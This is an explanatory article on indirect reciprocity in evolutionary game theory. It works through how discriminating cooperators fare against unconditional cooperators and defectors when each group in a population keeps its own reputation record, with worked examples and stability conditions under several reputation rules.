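# When discriminating cooperators resist unconditional cooperators and defectors in populations divided into groups

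## What are discriminating cooperators, and what could displace them?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. For example, Ana helps Ben, who never returns the favor, but Carla hears what Ana did and later helps Ana. Biologists use the idea to explain why people help others they are unlikely to meet again, and they study it mostly in small mathematical models. These models center on the discriminator, a conditional cooperator who helps people with a good reputation and refuses to help people with a bad one. One question is whether a population of discriminators can last when a few people who help everybody, or a few who help nobody, appear in it.

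Theorists know exactly when discriminators can resist unconditional cooperators and defectors if the whole population shares one record of reputations. But people live in groups, and gossip probably travels better within groups than between them. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, modelled a population in which each group keeps its own record. They found that either unconditional cooperators or defectors may then displace discriminators, depending on how often people deal with members of their own group, how many groups there are, and how observers turn acts into reputations.

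### The donation game and its players

The basic encounter is the donation game. Two people are picked at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can help, which costs the donor c and gives the recipient a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither gains or loses anything.

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and helping means spending an afternoon repairing a leaking roof. Ben first asks Dov, who refuses and stays at 0. Ben then asks Ana, who does the work and is down 1. A month later Ana's own roof leaks. Carla has heard that Ana helped Ben, so she repairs it, and Ana gains 3 and ends up 2 ahead. When Dov's roof leaks, Carla stays at home because she has heard about the refusal, and Dov ends up with 0. Dov does worse than Ana, even though refusing leaves a person 1 better off than helping in each encounter.

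The models assume an infinitely large population in which no pair of players meets more than once, so nobody can repay a helper directly (Masuda 2012, *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*).

Carla is a discriminator. In her place, an unconditional cooperator (ALLC in the papers) would have worked on both roofs, and an unconditional defector (ALLD) on neither. The three types differ only in what they do as donors.

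A population of unconditional cooperators earns the highest average payoff possible in this game. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, each person loses 1 and gains 3, for a net gain of 2. But a lone defector among them gains 3 and loses nothing, so Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, rule out unconditional cooperation as a stable state. That leaves discriminators as the only candidates for lasting cooperation, unless people can also give up some of their own payoff to punish each other.

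### Four reputation rules

Carla refused Dov. A neighbour who saw this might think less of Carla for withholding help, or might think that Dov had it coming. A reputation rule (many papers call it a social norm) settles such cases. It tells an observer which reputation to give a donor, depending on what the donor did and, under most rules, on the reputation of the recipient. Reputations are either good or bad, and under the rules considered here each new act as donor replaces the old reputation entirely. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, compare the four best-known rules side by side:

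| Donor's act and recipient's reputation | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

The rules agree on how to judge conduct toward good recipients. If Ben was in good standing, Ana is good and Dov is bad under every rule. The rules differ on Carla. Under image scoring only the act matters, so her refusal makes her bad. Shunning also makes her bad, because under that rule anyone who deals with a bad recipient becomes bad, whether they help or refuse. Carla is good under both simple standing and stern judging. These two differ only in that someone who helps Dov stays good under simple standing but becomes bad under stern judging. Nakamura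 and Masuda analyse image scoring, simple standing and stern judging, but not shunning.

Observers also make mistakes. With a small probability μ, called the assessment error, an observer records the opposite of what the rule prescribes, so at μ = 0.01 one deserving donor in a hundred is recorded as bad. The analysis needs these errors. If everyone is a discriminator, everyone starts out good and observers never err, then nobody turns bad, nobody refuses to help, and discriminators behave exactly like unconditional cooperators. As Masuda explains, the different types earn different payoffs only when good and bad people coexist.

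How well discriminators do also depends on who holds the record. Under public assessment, everyone shares a single record, so a false entry misleads everyone in the same way. Under private assessment, each person keeps a separate record, two people can disagree about the same recipient, and discriminators fare much worse. Nakamura and Masuda's model lies between the two, with public assessment inside each group and something like private assessment across groups.

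### What counts as an invasion

People who earn higher payoffs leave more offspring or attract more imitators, so their type becomes more common. A mutant type invades if it earns more than the residents while it is still too rare to affect them. Discriminators are evolutionarily stable if none of the mutant types under consideration can invade.

The value of such a result depends on which mutants are tested. Nakamura and Masuda test two, the unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector, and require the discriminator to earn more than either. They do not test what Masuda calls the anti-discriminator, who helps players with bad reputations and refuses those with good ones, or a player who helps anyone in the same group and refuses all outsiders. The reputation rule is set outside the model and does not evolve with behaviour.

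Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, apply a more demanding test to populations with one public record. Donors can consider their own reputation as well as the recipient's, which gives four situations and 2⁴ = 16 ways of behaving across them. The residents have to beat the other 15. They also keep the reputation rule fixed, arguing that a rare mutant cannot change a record that the whole population shares.

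When Nakamura and Masuda find discriminators stable, they have shown that the two simplest alternative strategies fail to displace them, but a more sophisticated strategy might still succeed. When they find discriminators unstable, they don't need to test more strategies, since one successful invader is enough to show instability.

Stability also doesn't explain how discriminators became common. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that universal defection is stable too, whatever the reputation rule. According to Sasaki and colleagues, discriminators cannot take over a population of defectors under any of the four rules while their share is below c/b. With the numbers from the roof story, they would have to start as at least a third of the population.

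### How each mutant could win

In a single group with a public record, let g be the share of discriminators in good standing. A discriminator helps only recipients in good standing, so over one turn as donor and one as recipient, it loses cg and gains bg on average.

A defector pays nothing and receives b·g_D, where g_D is the chance that a defector is in good standing. The defector's advantage over the residents is therefore

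cg − b(g − g_D).

The first term is what a defector gains by not helping, and the second is what it loses by having a worse reputation. Defectors cannot invade as long as observers catch them often enough for the loss to exceed the gain.

An unconditional cooperator pays c every time, which is c(1 − g) more than a discriminator pays. The extra money goes to people in bad standing. If g_C is the chance that the cooperator is in good standing, the advantage over the residents is

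b(g_C − g) − c(1 − g).

Unconditional cooperators are a less obvious threat because they give more help than discriminators, who refuse bad recipients. But where nearly everyone has a good reputation, they give very little extra help, and a slight advantage in reputation would make up for it. They may gain that advantage because they never refuse anyone. Discriminators must sometimes refuse, and an observer may hold a refusal against them, either because the rule makes no allowance for justified refusals or because the observer believes the recipient was good. Under stern judging, however, unconditional cooperators risk their own reputations, since a donor who helps a bad recipient gets a bad name.

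### Results for one group with a public record

If all encounters happen within one group, Nakamura and Masuda's payoff formulas give the following averages for b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.01. The last three columns show what a resident discriminator and each of the two rare mutants earn over one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| Rule | Residents in good standing | Discriminator | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector |
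|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 1.00 | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| Simple standing | 99% | 1.98 | 1.97 | 0.06 |
| Stern judging | 99% | 1.98 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Shunning | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Image scoring fails badly because, as Sasaki and colleagues describe it, a bad image is contagious. A discriminator who refuses to help a bad person becomes bad, the next discriminator refuses to help that one and becomes bad too, and so on. Any error rate above zero eventually leaves half the population with a bad image. An unconditional cooperator has a good image 99 percent of the time and earns nearly twice as much as the resident discriminators. Once unconditional cooperators are common, defectors can exploit them. Panchanathan and Boyd also found in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when errors occur, whereas a strategy based on standing,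 which also takes account of a donor's intent, can.

Under shunning, bad reputations spread as they do under image scoring, and half the population ends up in bad standing. Unlike under image scoring, however, unconditional cooperators get nothing in return for helping bad recipients. Discriminators are therefore stable against both unconditional cooperators and defectors, but they are only half as well off as they could be. Ohtsuki and colleagues require a rule to support full cooperation as well as stability. For a population of discriminators, every rule that meets both requirements counts refusing to help a bad recipient as good.

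Under simple standing and stern judging, discriminators beat both mutants and help each other almost all the time. Both rules came out of a wider search. In *How should we define goodness?*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) let the new reputation depend on the donor's act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which make 4,096 cases when combined with the 16 ways of behaving. Ohtsuki and Iwasa checked them all and found eight that sustain a high level of cooperation, now known as the "leading eight". In all eight, helping good people is good, refusing to help them is bad, and refusing to help bad people is good. In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) attributed the success of these rules to their being nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. People keep cooperating with each other, they identify defectors and refuse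 to help them without losing their own good reputation, and someone with a bad reputation can regain a good one. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the eight that ignore the donor's previous reputation.

Glynatsi and colleagues have since worked out the exact conditions for any error rate. For rules of this simpler kind, the argument is short and starts with the value of a good name. A person's name lasts until their next turn as donor. In each round that involves them, they are equally likely to be donor or recipient, so on average they have one turn as recipient before then. In each such turn, a discriminating donor gives b to someone with a good name and nothing to someone with a bad one, so a good name is worth b on average.

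When a donor meets a good recipient, helping raises the donor's chance of a good reputation from μ to 1 − μ. This is worth (1 − 2μ)b, so the donor should help if (1 − 2μ)b exceeds c. Discriminators refuse to help bad recipients, which is stable only if helping one adds less than c to the donor's expected future benefit. Helping a bad recipient adds nothing to that benefit under simple standing and shunning, and reduces it under stern judging. Under image scoring, it adds (1 − 2μ)b, the same as helping a good recipient. Discriminators therefore cannot be stable under image scoring for any b, c and μ, because (1 − 2μ)b would have to be both larger and smaller than c.

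At best, observers who use image scoring can make every type of donor earn the same. To do this, they must overlook refusals with exactly the right probability, about two-thirds for the numbers used here. Glynatsi and colleagues call such a rule an equalizer. Selection then neither favors nor opposes mutants.

For simple standing and stern judging the whole condition comes down to

b/c > 1/(1 − 2μ).

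If observers get 1 percent of their entries wrong (μ = 0.01), discriminators hold out when the benefit b is more than about 1.02 times the cost c. So when errors are rare, b needs to be only slightly larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators hold out until observers get a third of their entries wrong. Ohtsuki and colleagues had already published an equivalent inequality in 2009. Glynatsi and colleagues add donors who mean to help but fail, and observers who mistake a refusal for help. With all three kinds of error at 10 percent, b must be about 1.54 times c.

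Simple standing and stern judging thus have the same threshold, but stern judging protects discriminators better. Under simple standing, a discriminator earns only μc more than an unconditional cooperator, or 0.01 in the table, because the cooperator wastes help on the few people in bad standing. Under stern judging, the gap is μ[c + b(1 − 2μ)], roughly 0.04, because the cooperator also loses reputation. Glynatsi and colleagues find the same pattern when they average over all 15 alternative ways of behaving, and they suspect that the larger gap explains why stern judging has done so well in evolutionary simulations.

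Both gaps are small, but they do not need to be large when there is one shared record. The donor and the observer read the same entry about the recipient, so when a discriminator refuses to help someone bad, the observer knows that the recipient was bad. With separate records, the observer might not know this.

### Ingroup interaction and the number of groups

Nakamura and Masuda split an infinitely large population into M groups of equal size, with M at least 2. Each group has one observer, who sees what every donor in the population does and assigns each donor a reputation in that group's record. Everybody therefore has M reputations, one in each record. The observers normally all apply the same rule but make errors independently. A donor looks up the recipient's reputation only in the record of the donor's own group.

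The second quantity is the ingroup interaction probability θ, the chance that donor and recipient belong to the same group. Under random mixing, θ equals each group's share of the population, 1/M. Membership then has no influence on who meets whom, although it still determines which record the donor reads. People interact with insiders more often than under random mixing if θ is above 1/M, and less often if it is below, as travelling traders might. Whether a given θ favours insiders therefore depends on the number of groups. A value of 0.2 is a strong preference for insiders in a population of 50 groups, where random mixing would give 0.02, but a preference for outsiders in a population of two groups, where it would give 0.5.

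At θ = 1, the groups do not interact and each has its own public record. Nakamura and Masuda's stability conditions for simple standing and stern judging then reduce to b > c, which matches the results for a single group. When θ is close to 0 and there are very many groups, a donor rarely shares a record with the recipient or with most of the observers, and Nakamura and Masuda interpret this limit as private assessment.

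For intermediate values of θ, a person's income as a recipient depends on their own group's record with weight θ and on the other groups' records with weight 1 − θ. With ten groups and θ = 0.6, the other nine groups' records determine the outcome in 40 percent of a person's turns as recipient.

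## How do insiders and outsiders come to see the same person differently?

A donor's own group judges the donor by the record the donor consulted. Every other group uses its own record, which may have a different entry for the recipient. A refusal that the donor's group considers justified can therefore look selfish to another group, even though all observers apply the same rule. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, any difference in how people treat insiders and outsiders comes only from this mismatch.

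### The five situations

After a donor acts, each of the M observers looks up the recipient in their own group's record and judges the donor accordingly. Observers never compare records, and the rule does not depend on group membership.

The single observer represents whatever gives a group a common opinion. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, analyse a similar model and suggest two interpretations. Gossip may spread fast enough within a group that all its members agree, or the group may have an institution that announces its judgments to every member.

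What an observer makes of a donor depends partly on where the recipient and the observer belong. Nakamura and Masuda distinguish five situations:

| Observer belongs to | Recipient belongs to | Probability | With M = 10 and θ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's group | Donor's group | θ | 60% |
| Donor's group | Another group | 1 − θ | 40% |
| Another group | Donor's group | θ | 60% |
| Another group | Observer's group | (1 − θ)/(M − 1) | 4.4% |
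| Another group | A third group | (1 − θ)(M − 2)/(M − 1) | 35.6% |

The first two rows cover the observer in the donor's own group, and the other three cover any one outside observer. The probabilities in each set add up to 1.

In the first two rows, the donor and the observer read the same entry, so they cannot disagree about the recipient. In the other three, they read different entries. The donor has the insider's view of the recipient in the third row, and the observer has it in the fourth. In the fifth, both are outsiders to the recipient. The fifth situation never occurs if there are only two groups.

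### The averaged equations

An exact account would have to track each person's reputation in every group's record. With ten groups, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Nakamura and Masuda reduce these to two averages: g_in, the probability that a person is good in their own group's record, and g_out, the probability that a person is good in another group's record. To do this, they use the approximation that the donor's and the observer's opinions of a recipient are independent.

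Suppose everyone is a discriminator. A donor meets an insider with probability θ and an outsider otherwise, so the chance that the donor reads a good entry is

s = θ·g_in + (1 − θ)·g_out.

If the entry is good, the donor helps, and the observer at home records the donor as good with probability 1 − μ. If the entry is bad, the donor refuses. Let r be the chance that refusing a bad recipient earns a good reputation. Each new verdict replaces the old one, so reputations settle when

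g_in = s(1 − μ) + (1 − s)r.

The equation for outside observers needs one more quantity, the chance h that helping a bad recipient earns a good reputation. If the donor considers the recipient good with probability x and the observer does so with probability y, then the observer records the donor as good with probability

A(x, y) = xy(1 − μ) + x(1 − y)h + (1 − x)yμ + (1 − x)(1 − y)r.

In the first term, both consider the recipient good, and the donor's help meets with approval. In the second, the donor helps someone whom the observer considers bad. The third term is the refusal that looks selfish: the donor has a bad entry for the recipient and the observer has a good one. In the fourth, both consider the recipient bad. Weighting the three outside situations by their probabilities gives

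g_out = θ·A(g_in, g_out) + [(1 − θ)/(M − 1)]·A(g_out, g_in) + [(1 − θ)(M − 2)/(M − 1)]·A(g_out, g_out).

The reputation rule enters only through h and r:

| Rule | h (helps a bad recipient) | r (refuses a bad recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 − μ | μ |
| Simple standing | 1 − μ | 1 − μ |
| Stern judging | μ | 1 − μ |

Nakamura and Masuda found that the two equations have exactly one stable solution under each rule.

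### Equilibrium reputations

Under image scoring, observers judge only the act, and those in every group see the same act, so they all reach the same verdict apart from errors. Both equations become g = μ + (1 − 2μ)s, and the solution is g_in = g_out = 1/2. Observers therefore judge insiders no more favorably than outsiders, but they consider half of each bad.

Simple standing and stern judging both give g_in = 1 − μ for all values of θ and M. A discriminator always acts according to the recipient's reputation in the discriminator's own group, and the observer in that group judges the act by the same reputation. A discriminator can therefore lose its good reputation within the group only through an observer's error, and its next act as a donor will usually restore it.

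Outside the group, the two rules part ways. Under simple standing, a donor can get a bad name with an outside observer in two ways. The observer may make an error, or the donor may refuse someone whom the observer considers good. When errors are rare, the second happens about as often as the donor reads a bad entry, which is θμ for insiders plus (1 − θ)(1 − g_out) for outsiders. Hence

1 − g_out ≈ μ + θμ + (1 − θ)(1 − g_out),

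and solving for g_out gives

g_out ≈ 1 − μ(1 + θ)/θ.

With μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6, outsiders are in good standing about 97.3 percent of the time. At this level of approximation, the result does not depend on the number of groups. The formula fails when θ is nearly as small as μ, because bad entries are then no longer rare.

Under stern judging, an outside observer approves of a donor if the observer and the donor agree about the recipient. If both consider the recipient good, the donor helps and should have helped. If both consider the recipient bad, the donor refuses and should have refused. If they disagree, the donor does the wrong thing in the observer's eyes, whichever of them has the good entry. Therefore

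g_out = μ + (1 − 2μ) × (chance of agreement).

In all three outside situations, at least one of the two opinions belongs to someone outside the recipient's group. If outsiders' opinions are no better than a coin toss, the two opinions agree half the time, so g_out = 1/2 solves the equation.

g_out cannot stay above 1/2 if observers make errors. The chance of agreement is 1/2 + 2(x − 1/2)(y − 1/2), so in each of the three situations the excess of g_out over 1/2 is multiplied by twice the excess of the other opinion, which is at most 1. Errors multiply the result by a further 1 − 2μ. The excess therefore shrinks toward zero each time people's reputations are renewed, for any θ and any M. Making errors rarer slows the decline, but g_out still falls to 1/2. Everyone can stay good in every record only if observers never err.

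Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, reached the same value of 1/2 without assuming that opinions are independent. Their population had no groups, and each person kept a private record. In one simulation, 100 people all started with good reputations, 99 percent of them saw each act, and they misjudged 1 percent of what they saw. After 50 encounters, most of them still agreed about any given person. After 5,000 encounters, or about 50 acts per person, their opinions no longer showed any pattern.

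### How one mistaken entry spreads

Suppose a village on a hill and a village by a harbour each have their own observer. Ana, Ben and Carla live on the hill, and Emil lives by the harbour. Both observers have recorded everyone as good, except that the harbour observer has recorded Ben as bad by mistake.

Ana repairs Ben's roof. The hill observer sees her help a good man and records her as good. The harbour observer thinks Ben is bad. Under simple standing, helping a bad person still counts as good, so both villages think well of Ana despite the mistake about Ben. Under stern judging, the harbour observer records Ana as bad.

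Next, Carla helps Ana, so under stern judging the harbour observer records Carla as bad too. By now Ben may have helped someone both villages consider good, which restores his reputation at the harbour. The original mistake would then be gone from the record, but the villages would still disagree about Ana and Carla, neither of whom did anything unusual.

Finally, Ana asks Emil for help. He refuses because the harbour record lists her as bad. The harbour observer approves. The hill observer, whose record lists Ana as good, considers the refusal unjustified and records Emil as bad. Each village's record now lists someone from the other village as bad, although all four people have followed their own records.

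Simple standing stops a disagreement from spreading to the donor only when the donor helps. If Ben had first asked Emil instead of Ana, Emil would have refused, and the hill observer would have recorded Emil as bad under either rule. Under stern judging, the disagreement spreads to the donor whether the donor helps or refuses.

*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) explains the success of simple standing under private assessment in the same way. When two observers disagree about someone, both still approve of a donor who helps that person. Uchida and Sasaki say that stern judging cannot repair a disagreement between two observers.

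In the two villages, the spread is easy to count. Ben will on average be a recipient once before his next turn as donor. Under simple standing, the harbour's mistake about him does harm only if that one donor comes from the harbour, which happens with probability 1 − θ. The donor then has a bad name on the hill, and the same reasoning applies to that entry. With θ = 0.6, one mistake leads to

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67

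mistaken entries on average, including the first. In general the total is 1/θ.

Such a chain can start when the observer in the other village makes an error about a donor, which happens with probability μ. It can also start when the home record contains an error about a recipient, so that a neighbour refuses that person and loses standing in the other village. This adds θμ. Multiplying the sum μ(1 + θ) by the chain length 1/θ again gives the formula for simple standing.

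Under stern judging, every disagreement about a recipient produces a disagreement about the donor, wherever the donor comes from. The series becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. Only another error can stop disagreements from spreading, when an observer mistakenly records a donor as good instead of bad. Once errors remove disagreements as fast as they create them, the villages agree about a recipient only half the time.

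### Overall cooperation and ingroup bias

Discriminators help exactly those people whom their own group's record lists as good. So g_in is also the share of insiders they help, and g_out the share of outsiders. The overall rate of help is s, and Nakamura and Masuda measure ingroup bias as g_in − g_out. For μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6:

| Rule | Help to insiders | Help to outsiders | Help overall | Ingroup bias |
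|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Simple standing | 99% | 97.3% | 98.3% | 1.7 points |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% | 79.4% | 49 points |

Under simple standing, overall cooperation is about 1 − μ/θ and the bias is about μ/θ. Under stern judging, cooperation is (1 + θ)/2 − μθ and the bias is 1/2 − μ. Nakamura and Masuda write the last term of the cooperation formula with a plus sign in their running text, but their table has the minus sign that follows from their definition.

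Both rules achieve 99 percent cooperation in a single group. Dividing the record lowers that by less than one percentage point under simple standing here, and by almost twenty under stern judging. The loss also depends on how often people meet outsiders. Under stern judging, overall help is 94.1 percent when θ is 0.9 but only 59.8 percent when θ is 0.2. The bias under stern judging is 49 points regardless of θ and M. Under simple standing, the bias grows as ingroup encounters become rarer, but it is still only about 5 points at θ = 0.2.

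Nakamura and Masuda also studied observers who mix the two rules, judging sternly with probability α and by simple standing otherwise. Cooperation falls and bias rises as α increases. With two groups and the same θ and μ as in the table, the averaged equations give the following rates of help to outsiders:

| Chance of judging sternly (α) | Help to outsiders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 80% |
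| 1 | 50% |

Stern judging is therefore most harmful when observers almost always apply it, because even an occasional lenient verdict ends a chain of bad reputations. Nakamura and Masuda also found that, under mixed rules, there was less bias when there were fewer groups.

Kessinger and colleagues obtained a similar pattern from somewhat different assumptions. In their model, each group judges a person by one act drawn at random from the latest round, so two groups may reach their verdicts from different acts. Donors who mean to help also sometimes fail. With two equal groups, random mixing and both kinds of error at 2 percent, they report these shares of people in good standing:

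| Rule | In their own group's eyes | In the other group's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 34% | 34% |
| Simple standing | 96% | 90% |
| Stern judging | 97% | 47% |
| Shunning | 6% | 2% |

For the same assessment error and θ = 0.5, Nakamura and Masuda's formulas give 98 and 94 percent under simple standing, and 98 and 50 percent under stern judging. In both models, simple standing produces a small gap and stern judging a large one.

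In Kessinger and colleagues' figures for shunning, about a third of a single group would be in good standing at these error rates, so dividing the population into two groups destroys most of what little cooperation there was. An outside observer who shuns approves of a donor only if the observer and the donor both consider the recipient good. The donor therefore gets a bad reputation if they disagree about the recipient or agree that the recipient is bad. The gap between insiders and outsiders is only 4 points because hardly anyone gets help.

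### Bias without group labels

Neither donors nor observers in these models consider group membership. A hill villager who refuses to help someone from the harbour does so because that person has a bad entry, and would refuse a next-door neighbour with the same entry. Nakamura and Masuda contrast this with psychological experiments on ingroup favoritism, in which subjects see a cue to the other person's group and prefer to cooperate with their own. Someone who saw only who helped whom might struggle to distinguish the two, since insiders get more help in both cases.

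The two kinds of bias need different remedies. Hiding group labels would change nothing in Nakamura and Masuda's model, because nobody uses them, but merging the records would remove the bias completely. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024), in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, consider groups that together set up one institution to broadcast everyone's reputation. Donors and observers then always read the same entry, so discriminators help outsiders as often as insiders. For stern judging with μ = 0.01 and θ = 0.6, a shared record would raise the overall rate of help from 79.4 to 99 percent.

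## When do unconditional cooperators take over?

In a divided population, discriminators who refuse to help can lose their good reputation in other groups. Unconditional cooperators avoid this loss, and they take over if the loss is greater than what they give up by helping more often.

### The two payoffs

Nakamura and Masuda give the average payoff of a resident discriminator, over one turn as donor and one as recipient, as

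(b − c)·s, where s = θ·g_in + (1 − θ)·g_out.

As before, s is the overall rate of help. Residents meet only other discriminators, so they give help at rate s, losing c each time, and receive help at the same rate, gaining b each time.

A rare unconditional cooperator earns

b·[θ·C_in + (1 − θ)·C_out] − c.

The cost c appears in full because this donor helps every time. C_in and C_out are the chances that the cooperator has a good reputation in its own group and in another group. If an observer considers the recipient good with probability y, the cooperator earns a good reputation with probability y(1 − μ) + (1 − y)h, where h is again the chance that helping a bad recipient earns a good reputation. The cooperator's own group may assign the recipient a different reputation, but that makes no difference because the cooperator never checks it.

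Write C for the bracket in the cooperator's payoff, the average standing across all the people the cooperator might ask for help. The cooperator's advantage over the residents is then

b(C − s) − c(1 − s).

This has the same form as the advantage in a single group, with C and s in place of g_C and g.

### Simple standing

Under simple standing, helping is good whoever the recipient is. An unconditional cooperator is therefore in good standing with probability 1 − μ in every record and earns b(1 − μ) − c, whatever θ and M are. Residents help each other at a rate of about 1 − μ/θ, so they earn about (b − c)(1 − μ/θ). Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives

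(μ/θ)·[b(1 − θ) − c].

The advantage is negative, and discriminators keep unconditional cooperators out, as long as

b/c < 1/(1 − θ).

The bracket compares what a discriminator loses by refusing to help with what she saves. Suppose the hill record lists Ben as bad by mistake, and Carla saves c by refusing to repair his roof. The hill observer approves, but the harbour observer, who thinks well of Ben, gives her a bad name. As Glynatsi and colleagues showed for a single record, a good name among discriminators is worth b. Carla has lost hers only among outsiders, whom she will ask for help with probability 1 − θ, so her expected loss is b(1 − θ). With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 0.6, she loses 1.2 to save 1. An unconditional cooperator would have repaired the roof and ended up 0.2 ahead of her. Residents face this choice with probability μ/θ, which is the factor in front of the bracket.

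This reasoning assumes that every other group considers Ben good. That is accurate for two groups when errors are rare. With more than two groups, some of the other groups may share the hill group's opinion of Ben, which would make the true limit higher.

The following payoffs are for b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.01, ignoring terms of order μ²:

| θ | Upper limit on b/c | Discriminator | Unconditional cooperator | Cooperator's advantage |
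|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.900 | 1.970 | +0.070 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.967 | 1.970 | +0.003 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.978 | 1.970 | −0.008 |

Unconditional cooperators get the same payoff in every row, while discriminators do worse at low θ. At b/c = 3, discriminators need at least two-thirds of all encounters to take place within groups. By this formula, the requirement is the same for two groups as for fifty.

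### Why a larger benefit makes discriminators more vulnerable

With a single public record, a larger benefit b makes it easier for discriminators to survive, because a good reputation is worth more and, under simple standing, a justified refusal never damages it. With several records, a justified refusal does damage the discriminator's reputation in other records. The resulting loss grows with b, while the saving from refusing stays at c. At θ = 0.6, raising b from 2 to 10 raises the loss from 0.8 to 4. A larger b therefore helps discriminators resist defectors but makes them more vulnerable to unconditional cooperators.

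Kessinger and colleagues found the same effect in terms of average reputation. When both their error rates are 2 percent, discriminators who follow simple standing keep cooperators out only if they consider each other good at least about 92 percent of the time at b/c = 2, or 95 percent at b/c = 5. In their population with two groups and random mixing, the average is about 93 percent, so discriminators would keep cooperators out at b/c = 2 but not at b/c = 5.

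There is also an upper limit on b/c when everyone keeps a separate record. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) lets mutants use a different reputation rule from the residents. With an assessment error of 10 percent, simple standing was stable at b/c = 3, but at 20 or more it gave way to mutants who consider everyone good and therefore help everyone, as unconditional cooperators do.

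### How strong is selection for the cooperator?

Under simple standing, the advantage of unconditional cooperators over discriminating cooperators is proportional to the error rate. In a population without errors, the two types behave alike. *The evolution of cooperation and diversity by integrated indirect reciprocity* (2023) treats unconditional cooperators in such a population as neutral mutants, which can become common by chance.

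Even with errors, selection for unconditional cooperators can be slow. At θ = 0.6 in the table, their advantage is less than 0.2 percent of a resident's payoff. If people left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, the unconditional cooperators' share would take several hundred generations to double at θ = 0.6 and about twenty at θ = 0.2. Selection against a rare defector is far stronger in these populations, because the defector earns roughly b − c = 2 less than the residents.

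The inequality b/c < 1/(1 − θ) therefore determines which type selection favors, but gives little information about how quickly one type replaces the other. When b/c is close to 1/(1 − θ), chance could easily outweigh selection in a population of realistic size.

### Image scoring

Image scoring fails for the same reason as in a single group. Residents are in good standing half the time in every record, and an unconditional cooperator with probability 1 − μ. The cooperator's advantage is

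½·[(1 − 2μ)b − c].

Neither θ nor M appears in this expression. Kessinger and colleagues likewise show that under image scoring, dividing a population into groups does not change reputations or the course of selection, as long as every group has the same mix of types.

Since b is larger than c, the advantage is positive whenever errors are rare. With b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.01, it is 0.97, about 300 times the advantage under simple standing at θ = 0.6. It also does not disappear as errors become rarer. If errors are so common that (1 − 2μ)b is less than c, defectors invade instead of cooperators, because a good reputation is then not worth the cost of helping.

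### Stern judging

Stern judging usually protects discriminators, because anyone who helps a bad recipient gets a bad reputation. When errors are rare, resident discriminators help nearly all recipients from their own group and half of those from other groups. They therefore refuse to help with probability (1 − θ)/2, and almost all the recipients they refuse are from other groups.

Suppose the hill record lists Emil from the harbour as bad, there are M villages in all, and Carla helps him anyway. This costs her c and affects her reputation in three places:

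- At home, the observer disapproves. Carla loses her good name among the people she will ask for help with probability θ, which costs her θb.
- At the harbour, the observer almost certainly considers Emil good and approves, whereas a refusal would have given her a bad name. She will ask someone from the harbour with probability (1 − θ)/(M − 1), so she gains b(1 − θ)/(M − 1).
- In any third village, the observer is as likely to consider Emil good as bad. Helping and refusing are equally likely to earn approval, so on average she gains nothing.

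Adding these up and multiplying by the probability of a refusal gives Nakamura and Masuda's expression for the cooperator's advantage:

[(1 − θ)/2]·[b(1 − Mθ)/(M − 1) − c].

By helping Emil, Carla gains standing with his village and loses it with her own. This can pay only if she deals with his village more often than with her own, which means that θ must be below 1/M. The benefit must also be large enough to cover the cost of helping, so unconditional cooperators invade only if

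θ < 1/M and b/c > (M − 1)/(1 − Mθ).

With ten groups and θ = 0.05, Carla loses 0.05b at home by helping Emil and gains about 0.106b in his village. The difference is b/18, which exceeds c only if b is more than 18 times c. Under random mixing, θ is 0.1 and the gain and loss cancel, so no benefit is large enough. The ratio b/c needed is much lower with few groups, about 1.67 for two groups at θ = 0.2.

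Unconditional cooperators therefore become a threat only if people prefer outsiders as partners. When people prefer insiders, an unconditional cooperator earns less than a resident. With ten groups, θ = 0.6, b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.01, the cooperator earns 1.04 and the resident 1.59. However, stern judging leaves discriminators more exposed to defectors.

Mixing the two rules gives intermediate results. In Nakamura and Masuda's numerical solutions, having observers judge sternly more often raises the upper limit on b/c, but it also raises the smallest b/c at which discriminators can keep defectors out.

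### After unconditional cooperators invade

An invasion by unconditional cooperators does not reduce cooperation at first. Under simple standing, cooperation rises slightly because the newcomers help the few people whom discriminators refuse to help. The danger is that they also help defectors.

Let z be the share of discriminators in a population that otherwise consists of unconditional cooperators. When errors are rare, a lone defector under simple standing has a bad reputation almost everywhere and gets help only from the unconditional cooperators, so its payoff is about b(1 − z). Everyone else earns about b − c. Defectors can therefore invade once z falls below c/b, which is one-third when b = 3 and c = 1.

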